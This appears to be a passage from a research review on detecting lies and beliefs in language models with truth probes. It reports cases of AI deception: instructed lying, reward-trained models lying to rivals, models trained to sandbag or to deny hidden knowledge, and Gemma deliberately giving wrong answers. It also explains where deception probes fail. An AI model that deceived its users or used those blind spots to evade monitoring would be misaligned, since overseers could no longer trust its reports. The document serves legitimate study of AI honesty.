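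*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether probes can distinguish a model solving a maths problem from one justifying an answer it was given. It used seven open models from 2024 to 2026. In the justifying version, the model received the correct answer and an instruction to justify it. Both versions ended with the same correct answer, and the probes were not given activations from the instruction itself. The probes distinguished solving from justifying significantly better than chance in all seven models. For five of them, a classifier using only surface features of the text did little better than guessing. The difference between solving and justifying was weakest in models trained to imitate the output of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

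This suggests that the difference between working something out and making up a derivation isn't unique to Haiku. It doesn't replicate the cosine case, because the models that had to justify an answer already had the answer, so they weren't asserting a result they had no belief about.

There is also some evidence that the shape of an attribution graph is informative. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* covers systems that look up documents before answering.

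The 2026 paper reports that correct answers tended to have deep, well-connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had fragmented ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a graph with no clear path to the answer may indicate guessing as well as an imperfect tool. But the tool could also work worse on the questions that models find hard.

### Is everything a chatbot says bullshit?

This effort would be unnecessary if language models never had beliefs. Hicks, Humphries and Slater take roughly this view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They understand indifference to truth as the lack of any attitude towards whether an utterance is true, so a speaker with no attitudes is indifferent to everything it says. If ChatGPT has no mental states, then all its output is soft bullshit (the kind that needs no intention to mislead), including "The capital of France is Paris".

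On this view, mismatch detectors have a worse problem than missing some bullshit, because there are no beliefs or lies for them to detect. But the view puts all five ferry chatbots in one category, even though the sincere one would change its answer if the fare changed and the bullshitting ones wouldn't. Anyone deciding which chatbot to trust needs a word for that difference, whether or not "belief" is the right one.

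Fisher (2024) raises two objections to the argument that chatbots are bullshitters. First, indifference might require a positive attitude of not caring, which a system without mental states can't have. Second, and more fundamentally, such a system might not be able to say anything. On the standard view, a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. Wind in the trees can make a noise like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If chatbots also lack the right intentions, calling them bullshitters is a category error.

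But Fisher thinks the comparison with the wind leaves out something important, because people design chatbots to answer questions. When a user asks for the capital of France, the reply does the same job as a person's answer. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention mental states. Under her definition, a model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement without first assessing whether the statement is true. A story written at a user's request doesn't count, because the user isn't looking for facts.

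By this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It described how he lost his balance in front of photographers and came out soaked but smiling. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. This suggested to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its output for truth. One answer from each month is weak evidence for this, since chatbot output is partly random, and the developers may have made ChatGPT more cautious about stories involving real people. But the example does show that to apply her definition, we need to find out whether a model checks its output for truth.

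It is also unclear what counts as assessing a statement. When Haiku found the square root of 0.64, it used a calculation that generally gives the right result, but it may not have checked the answer separately. It would be odd to call that answer bullshit. A definition based on whether the model's statement depends on what is true handles this case better than one that requires a check.

### Beliefs as a means to prediction

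The sceptical argument usually starts from the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Bender and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such a model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, since all it does is predict sequences. He allowed that it contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. Someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

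In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. In decision theory, an agent chooses by combining its beliefs, represented as probabilities, with its desires, represented as utilities. It needs accurate beliefs even if it places no value on accuracy. Similarly, a model that distinguishes true statements from false ones may predict text better, because people often write true things.

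This shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, not that any particular model has them. Levinstein and Herrmann don't argue that beliefs must exist because probes have found them. In the same paper, they trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on a larger Llama model, and these also failed on negated statements. Depending on the layer, the probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones.

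They also describe two kinds of situation in which the pressure towards true beliefs disappears. In the first, an agent benefits from having beliefs but not from their being accurate, as when it does better by misjudging the payoffs of a game. In the second, an agent does as well or better without forming a belief, because learning about its surroundings wouldn't improve what it does. A model trained to deny something by reflex may be in this position. They therefore conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Part of the sceptics' case still remains open, because someone could accept that a model keeps track of something like truth and deny that its internal states are about the world.

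Training text often depends on Paris being the capital of France, so representing that fact helps a model predict the text. The cosine of 23,423 may never appear in training. To predict text about cosines like that one, the model mostly needs to have learned what cosines look like, for instance that they lie between −1 and 1 and that people often write them with several decimals. The model could well have a belief about Paris and none about the cosine, yet state both in the same confident tone. Asking whether language models have beliefs is therefore probably too broad a question to show what a lie detector will miss.

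### Familiar and unfamiliar names

If models have beliefs about some things and not others, their internals might differ between the two cases. Lindsey and colleagues found such a difference in Haiku. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Haiku apparently had no information about anyone of that name, but a sport is the natural continuation. When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

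The graph suggests that features for "can't answer" are active by default in a chat. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, so a question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". To test this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport (sometimes chess). In effect, they had made Haiku assert something it had no belief about. However, they generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, so this result doesn't show how often Haiku does the same without intervention.

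They also found a naturally occurring case. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though Haiku didn't know the answer.

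So these features may respond to whether Haiku recognises a name, and recognising a name isn't the same as having a belief about the statement that follows. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what Haiku knows. The Karpathy answer isn't clearly bullshit either. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field, so the answer was a reasonable guess, though Haiku should have said it was guessing.

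### Lies and hallucinations

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared the false answers a model gives when told to lie with what they call hallucinations, the false answers it gives when trying to answer correctly. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and found similar lying mechanisms in a Qwen model.

In one example, researchers told Llama to lie about the capital of Australia. They then used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. At the question mark, the late layers pointed confidently to Canberra. Over the next few tokens, the candidates included New York, Sydney and Perth, before Llama answered "Melbourne". Much like Frankfurt's liar, Llama had the true answer available before it produced the false one.

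Huan and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that its lies depended on. They used questions that Llama got wrong less than 10% of the time normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the model was told to lie, switching off just 12 of them reduced its rate of false answers to about the normal rate. This worked because the model already had the correct answer. If it has no belief about a statement, switching off the same heads shouldn't reveal a true answer.

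They also compared the activations behind true answers, hallucinations and lies by plotting them along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the first few layers, true answers and hallucinations were hard to tell apart. In deeper layers all three groups separated, though with some overlap, and hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than lies were. We would expect this if lying involves something extra that ordinary wrong answers lack.

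Part of the result may have less interesting explanations. Llama told the lies under explicit instructions, such as "Tell me that Paris is the capital of Germany", so the lies may look different partly because their prompts were different. The hallucinations may also come from more obscure questions than the true answers. Huan and colleagues take the separation to suggest that the model has some imperfect awareness of whether its answers are true, but differences in how familiar the questions were could produce a similar separation. They didn't measure how well their "lying signal" would work as a detector.

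Their hallucination group also contains every wrong answer Llama gave while trying to be correct. Some of these answers may be honest errors, and others may be assertions without belief. Telling them apart would require a method with a third category for statements that the model represents as neither true nor false.

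## What does a truth probe report when there is no belief?

The usual truth probe has no third category for statements the model has no belief about. It gives them a score between 0 and 1, as it does any other statement.

Suppose a statement's activations h have no component along the probe's direction w. Then w·h is 0 in the formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b), so the score is sigmoid(b). If b = 0, the score is 0.5, which looks noncommittal. But if b = 1, the score is 0.73, which a user would read as "true".

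The value of b depends only on the training statements. Suppose w·h averages 5 for the true training statements and 1 for the false ones. Training would set b to −3 to put the dividing line halfway between them. Activations with no component along w would then score 0.05, lower than the 0.12 for a typical false statement. If a chatbot with no belief about the Torvik ferry's fares had such activations when it said that bicycles travel free, a mismatch detector would flag it as a liar.

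In practice, the activations usually have some component along w, perhaps because of the statement's topic or wording. But the probe was trained mostly on statements the model had a view on, so training did nothing to make its scores for other statements meaningful.

An unfinished sentence such as "The city of Tokyo is in" makes no claim until the next word, but a truth probe can still score each token. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, ran a two-class probe on every token of some short texts about cities, using Llama-3-8B, the probe often gave confident scores to words like "the" and "city". In one text, it correctly scored a false statement as false at the full stop (0.39), then returned 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text.

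A score near 0.5 is not a reliable sign that the model has no belief. A model without a belief can get a different score, and a model that scores near 0.5 may be uncertain because it has evidence on both sides. It may also have a firm belief that a poor probe fails to pick up. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that if the scores aren't calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the statements are true, nobody can tell an uncertain model from a weak probe.

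Calibration would only partly solve the problem. A probe is well calibrated at 0.5 if half of the statements it scores at 0.5 are true. It could still give that score both to "this fair coin will land heads" and to a claim about a ferry fare the model doesn't know. The model has all the relevant information about the coin and none about the fare, but a single probability doesn't show that difference.

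### A probe with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three categories by how strongly the model's internal knowledge, K, supports a statement s and its negation. They use two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

- s is true for the model if P(s | K) ≥ ζ.
- s is false for the model if P(not-s | K) ≥ ξ.
- s is neither if both kinds of support fall short.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. If the two kinds of support were ordinary probabilities, they would add up to 1, and "neither" would just mean that P(s | K) was between 0.2 and 0.8. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale, so a model could also have very little support for either. Even so, their definition of "neither" covers both uncertainty, as with the coin toss, and ignorance, as with the unknown fare.

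To detect the three categories, they trained three separate probes. One distinguishes true statements from everything else, another does the same for false statements, and the last does it for "neither". Each probe can use any token in the statement, because a claim like "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only becomes true or false at "Latvia". A further step rescales the three outputs and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

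p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

For example, if the rescaled outputs are 1 for true, 0 for false and 3 for neither, the probabilities are about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84.

The method then uses conformal prediction to decide whether to answer. It scores how badly each label fits, using the gap between that label's probability and the highest of the others. On a scale from 0 (a perfect fit) to 1, "neither" gets 0.14 in this example, "true" gets 0.86 and "false" gets 0.90. The researchers had set aside about a fifth of their labelled statements to measure how badly correct labels usually fit. The method drops a label if no more than about 10% of these correct labels fit as badly or worse. The probe answers if exactly one label remains, and otherwise abstains.

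A two-class probe may return 0.5 because it can't read the activations. This probe can abstain instead, which is a different result from "neither" and can show that the probe is weak.

Conformal prediction also guarantees that, if new statements resemble the ones set aside, the surviving labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. But this is an average over all the statements, so the rate for "neither" could be lower. And the "correct" label is the one the researchers assigned, which may not match what the model believes.

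### How well does it find "neither"?

The tests used 16 open models from 2024, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed ones that no model could have learned about. They generated fake names by recombining short runs of letters from real ones, then checked databases, word lists or search results to make sure the names didn't exist. Examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

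For comparison, they trained a two-class probe only on true and false statements and used conformal prediction to let it abstain. They counted a statement as "neither" unless conformal prediction left exactly one of the two labels. On Llama-3-8B, most of the statements about fake cities still got confident "true" or "false" scores. If the probe detected only truth and falsehood, neither label should have fitted them.

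The table shows the average Matthews correlation coefficient across the 16 models. The coefficient is 1 if a classifier gets everything right and 0 if its answers are no better than random. The researchers used the best layer for each model, which probably inflates both methods' scores a little.

| Statements about | Two-class probe that can abstain | Three-class probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.96 |
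| Medicines | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Word meanings | 0.40 | 0.87 |

These scores combine all three categories, but they set a minimum for the three-class probe's accuracy on "neither". Even if all its mistakes were on statements with fake names, it must have labelled roughly nine in ten of the fake cities and about three-quarters of the fake words correctly. The score for medicines is too low to support a similar estimate.

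The probe also worked on topics it wasn't trained on, though less well. After training on word meanings, it scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. After training on cities, it scored only 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word meanings.

So the models' activations do distinguish these "neither" statements from true and false ones, and a probe with only two categories discards that information.

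### Ignorance or invented names?

Every "neither" statement contains invented names, and no true or false statement does. The three-class probe may therefore have learned to detect names the model doesn't recognise. Success on a new topic doesn't rule this out, since the "neither" statements there contain invented names too. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features that responded to familiar names, and a probe could score well here by using similar features.

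A name detector would catch some assertions made without belief. It might work for the chatbot with no fare list, because the Torvik ferry is new to the model. It would not help with the cosine of 23,423, or with a shopping assistant that has plenty of information about a product but none about one feature.

It's also debatable whether a model should have no view about Staakess. A person who had never heard of the place might reasonably think it probably isn't in Marbate, because most cities aren't in any given country. A model that recognised both names as made up might represent the claim as false.

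The real statements have a related problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for assuming that a model knows whatever the training labels record. If a model has never seen the name "Bissau", for instance, a false statement about where it is should count as "neither". But they label their own real statements from reference databases, and half of the cities they chose are outside the 700 largest. If a small model does not know where one of those cities is, a statement about its location is a natural case of missing belief, but its label still trains the probe to call it true or false.

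A better test would vary whether the names are familiar separately from whether the model has the relevant facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using events from after the model's training ended, such as the result of a recent match between two famous football teams. The names would be familiar, but the result would not be in the training data. An experimenter could also do the reverse by putting "Staakess is the capital of Marbate" in the prompt and then testing the statement "Staakess is in Marbate." The names would still be unfamiliar, but the prompt would supply the information. If the probe detects ignorance, it should label the statement about the match "neither" and the one about Staakess "true."

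We also don't know whether the "neither" signal affects what a model says. The researchers tested the direction for "true" by adding it to the activations partway through a sentence, and this changed the probability of the correct ending more than the probability of a random ending. They didn't report the same test for "neither".

### When the probe and the output disagree

Another approach is to compare the probe's confidence with the model's confidence in its answer. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were small and old even then, to find out why probes often did better than the models' own answers. Some researchers had taken this to mean that the models were lying.

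One study compared the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer to each question with the probability from a linear probe. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", the model put 70% on "yes" and 20% on "no", while the probe gave "yes" only a 10% chance of being right.

They sorted such disagreements into three main kinds. In "confabulation", the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, as in the Sting example. They use the word "deception" because earlier papers did, and don't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different questions, so one is often right where the other is unsure.

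Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets of questions. They were common on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one side was uncertain.

A mismatch detector would catch the cases that Liu and colleagues call deception. Confabulation is closer to what we'd expect from an assertion without belief, because the model commits to an answer and the probe detects no definite view behind it. But the uncertainty could again come from the probe rather than the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions based on web searches, the probe was right only about 63% of the time, so a middling score there is weak evidence of what the model believed.

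On many questions, the probe was unsure but the model gave the right answer with high confidence. When Liu and colleagues averaged the probe's probabilities with the model's, using weights chosen on separate examples, accuracy rose above the probe's own in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on science questions, it rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The model must have been using some information that the linear probe didn't find. If we had treated every uncertain probe score as a missing belief, we would have wrongly concluded that the model was making up answers that it knew.

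### Falsehoods that look like recalled facts

A model may have plenty of information about a subject but none that answers the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) compares false answers that draw on information about the subject with false answers that don't. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near that city's in its training data. It might also say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland without drawing on any information about her.

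They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, based on facts from the database Wikidata. To see whether a wrong answer relied on the subject, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the tokens after it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

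They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of hallucination. The table shows the AUROCs of the LLaMA probes and of two simpler methods that don't use the model's activations.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
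| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The researchers used attention to sort the answers, so the attention results partly follow from the sorting. The other two probes show the same gap and provide more independent evidence for it. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

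The unassociated column looks encouraging for detecting absent belief. An answer about Brenda Johnston that draws on no knowledge of her is close to an assertion without belief, and the probes usually distinguish such answers from correct ones. But the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, distinguishes them nearly as well and requires no access to the model's internals. In the least popular group of subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations. The probes may be detecting obscure subjects, much as the three-class probe may be detecting fake names.

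The labels are also imprecise. "Unassociated" means blocking the subject changed the predictions no more than it did for the average correct answer. Many correct answers presumably fall below that average too, so some unassociated hallucinations may still rely on the subject a fair amount.

Associated hallucinations are harder to interpret because two different situations could produce them. The model may consistently represent Obama as having been born in Chicago, which would make its answer an honest error based on a false belief. Or it may have no belief about his birthplace and be completing the sentence with a city it associates with him. A lie detector should ignore the honest error, but a detector for absent belief should catch the guess. Cheang and colleagues sorted answers by how much they relied on the subject, so their results don't separate these cases. An experimenter might separate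 them through neutral elicitation, by asking about Obama's birthplace in ten different ways and seeing whether the model keeps saying Chicago.

If some of these answers are guesses, they will be hard to find, because they look much like recalled facts inside the model and tend to be about well-known subjects. For the most popular group of subjects, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper seems to be this kind of mistake.

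The same difficulty appeared in training. When the researchers trained LLaMA to decline questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After similar training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of the questions that led to them.

### Probes that track the expected answer

A probe's score may mean little when the model has no belief, but a probe may also fail to measure belief when the model has the relevant information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a simple game. A model's prompt states that an access flag is set to, for example, 1, and someone then asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

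Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value is always also the answer expected in the game. The training labels are then the same whether we want a probe for the truth or for the expected answer, so the data doesn't determine which one we get. In conversations with rivals, the true value and the expected answer differ.

One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them, and the first probe's low score doesn't mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

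A lie detector built on the first probe would treat some lies to rivals as honest answers. When the flag is 1 and the model tells a rival "0", the probe also gives 0. The assertion matches the supposed belief, so the detector wouldn't flag the lie. Testing the probe on additional honest conversations wouldn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

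Suppose the chatbot with no fare list says "free" because customers want to hear it. If its developers had trained their probe only on helpful, honest conversations, the probe might track the answer the situation calls for, and so give "free" a high score. The detector would then miss the bullshit systematically, rather than flagging some of it by luck. Nobody tested this in the game, where the model always had the flag's value in its prompt.

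Two of the reward-trained models, a version of Llama-8B and one of Mistral-7B, happened to learn something closer to bullshit. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, so the truth had no effect on their answers, which were false about half the time (46.5% and 53.5%). A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still read the flag perfectly. These models resemble the bullshitting chatbots that have a fare list and ignore it. A mismatch detector using that probe would mark roughly half of their answers to rivals as mismatches and pass the rest, although the same fixed habit produced them all.

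It's unclear whether the models believed anything about the flag. The prompt states its value, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it wasn't just reading a copied word. But, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction that predicts the truth well may have little effect on the answers. When the researcher added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

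Training on both kinds of conversation also isn't a full solution. The better probe had about twice as many examples as the other, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The better probe also needed dishonest conversations with known true answers, and developers may not have any from a model they haven't yet caught lying.

### When the wording changes

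If a model believes that Paris is in France, a typo in the statement should not change that belief. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth readings are as stable in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They took statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and three standard collections of questions, then added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish.

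Earlier studies had trained a probe on one kind of statement and tested it on another, so a failure could have been due to the probe. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on that same version. If the activations still separated true statements from false ones, the new probes should have been able to detect the difference.

On the original Azaria and Mitchell statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores generally fell as the text became less like normal writing, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to it. This happened on all four datasets and in most of the ten models. Scores fell fastest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly fell for the small Gemma-3 4B. Asking the model whether each statement was true also worked less well on the altered text, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

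Negation was an exception. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed on negated statements. When Haller and colleagues trained a similar probe on negated statements, it did as well on them as on the original statements, so the earlier failure seems to have come from the probe rather than from a lack of information in the model.

Some of these results have a less troubling explanation. Enough typos will make a city's name unrecognizable to anyone, and machine translation may change a statement's meaning. But Yoda's word order keeps all the words, and it still reduced the scores.

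If belief has to be stable, some of these models may have weaker beliefs than their results on neatly written statements suggest. Or the beliefs may be stable but stored in a form the probes can't find when the text is odd. Either way, a middling score for a badly typed question could come from the typing, and the model might have a clear view on the same question when a user spells it correctly.

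The three-class probe has this problem too, because invented names also make text improbable. A simple check would be to run the probe on "The city of Pariss is located in Frannce". If the probe labeled this "neither", it would be responding to the strange spelling, even though any model that can classify the correctly spelled sentence has the information it needs to classify this one.

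## Have lie-detector tests included assertions without belief?

Most tests deliberately exclude assertions without belief. Measuring how well a detector catches lies requires statements that the model believes are false, so experimenters usually check what the model believes and drop any question on which it has no clear belief. This is a sensible way to test a lie detector, but the resulting scores cover only lies. A few tests have probably included some assertions without belief by accident and labelled them as lies.

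### Ten answers out of ten

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used one of the stricter checks. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and asked a model each one ten times without any pressure. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then gave the model an answer key as a hint and, if it switched answers, counted the new one as deceptive.

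If a model has no idea of the answer and picks a letter at random, the chance that all ten picks match is

4 × (1/4)^10 = (1/4)^9 ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. A model that leans towards one letter and picks it 70% of the time passes about 3% of the time, since 0.7^10 is about 0.03. Even a model that gives its favourite answer 95% of the time fails on two questions in five. So the screen removes nearly all the questions on which the model is guessing or has only a weak preference.

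But giving the same answer ten times isn't quite the same as believing it. A model that picks C whenever it doesn't know the answer will pick C every time. The ferry chatbot with no fare list would also pass if it habitually says "free", even when the customer asks neutrally. Shuffling the options would expose the preference for C, and asking whether bicycles cost extra might expose the habit of giving cheerful answers. The experimenter also has to leave some randomness in how the model chooses its words, because otherwise it will give the same answer every time, whatever it believes.

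The discarded questions would be useful for studying bullshit, because a model that has no settled answer and adopts the one in the answer key is asserting something it has no belief about.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' method might have caught answers copied without belief. They added a follow-up question after the model's answer, such as whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On the larger Qwen models, one of their probes separated switched answers from honest ones almost perfectly. The same probe might work when the model has no view on the exam question, because the model could still represent that it had copied the key. But the screen had removed those questions, so the results don't show whether it would.

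### Other ways to check for belief

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instructed models to lie in answer to trivia questions. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A lucky guess is unlikely on an open-ended trivia question, so one correct answer is better evidence of belief than it would be on a four-option multiple-choice question.

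von Klinski and colleagues sampled five neutral answers to each of their yes-or-no questions and required the model's answer to agree with the facts. A model that answered at random would get all five right about 3% of the time.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) introduced another collection of tests, Liars' Bench, and reported that detectors often did little better than chance on it. They use the belief-only definition of a lie, so an assertion without belief doesn't count as one. Smith and colleagues describe how an early version of one of these tests applied the definition. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses and a warning that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. A wrong answer counted as deceptive if the model would have answered correctly without the warning.

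How well this works depends on how often the experimenter asks each question. With four options, a model that guesses at random will be right without the warning and wrong with it about 19% of the time (1/4 × 3/4). If the experimenter asks only once each way, some of the "lies" will be pairs of guesses. Cooney and colleagues report that this test contains unreliable labels.

Smith and colleagues found a different problem with it. The prompt told the model to reply with a single letter, but Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, to disrupt the user's plan. Gemma apparently knew that its answer was false, so it lied by the belief-only definition. It didn't lie by the traditional definition, because a model that announces its false answer isn't trying to fool anyone.

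Hollinsworth and colleagues set out their own definition more fully. A reply contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false in that context. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model says it when nobody applies pressure, and says the opposite when somebody does.
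- Training rewarded the model in a way that required it to learn the fact.

None of these applies when a model has no information about a statement, so the definition excludes the ferry chatbot with no fare list. But it includes the bullshitting chatbot whose list shows a €12 charge, because evidence in the prompt counts as belief even if the chatbot doesn't use it.

The definition also shaped the probes' training data, FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations in which the false replies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. Almost none of the replies came from the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed. The models were reading the replies instead of producing them, as in Berger's second experiment, so their activations can't show whether they would have said something false to deceive or out of indifference. A probe trained this way has no examples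 that could teach it to distinguish lying from bullshit or to recognise assertions without belief.

### Lies and reflexes

Belief is harder to check in a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to show some behaviour, such as denying a hidden goal, so they can test detectors on it. Model organisms have an advantage over instructed lies because the prompt contains no instruction that reveals the lie. But as with the model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice, a model organism's false answer may be a sincere belief or a reflex instead of a lie. Cooney and colleagues argue that this makes earlier test results hard to interpret.

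Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, where it plays instead of relieving itself. The owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. One test is for the owner to look sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably repeating what worked before, not trying to convince anyone.

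For their study, Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms. In three of them, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these teams, which had trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, wrote that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance.)

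Other developers had tried to rule out reflexes. One of the Liars' Bench models gives wrong answers to yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains certain phrases. Its developers tested it with phrases that were not in the training data and showed that it hadn't simply memorised the triggers. But the new phrases were related in meaning to the old ones, so the model could have learned a reflex that covered the whole group.

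The strongest evidence came from models trained to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. If such a model treats the user as a woman, it should use feminine forms when it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French. A model that had learned only to deny knowing her gender would not be expected to do this. When Cooney and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the earlier models, one trained to treat the user as a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

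### Detectors on better-verified lies

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some, for example, made up academic citations about AI safety or did badly on maths questions in English. All denied their behaviour when asked. They were reasoning models, and the researchers kept a denial only if the written reasoning, or chain of thought, showed clear signs of the hidden belief. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, then tells the user it has no information about their gender.

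They also tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks. The new gender models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

These checks are better than the earlier ones, but they aren't conclusive. The researchers had trained the organisms on written reasoning as well as answers, so an organism could have learned to write "I do know the user is female" as part of the trained behavior. Smith and colleagues also point out that when lies are labeled using the chain of thought, any deception the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest". An experimenter who has to demonstrate the hidden belief can use only lies that some method can already expose.

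Cooney and colleagues ran three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. The first was a deception probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design. The second was a probe that read the activations at the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie and used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

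The table shows median results for instructed lies and for the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
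| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' chains of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had used the same chains of thought to choose the lies, which gave that model an advantage.

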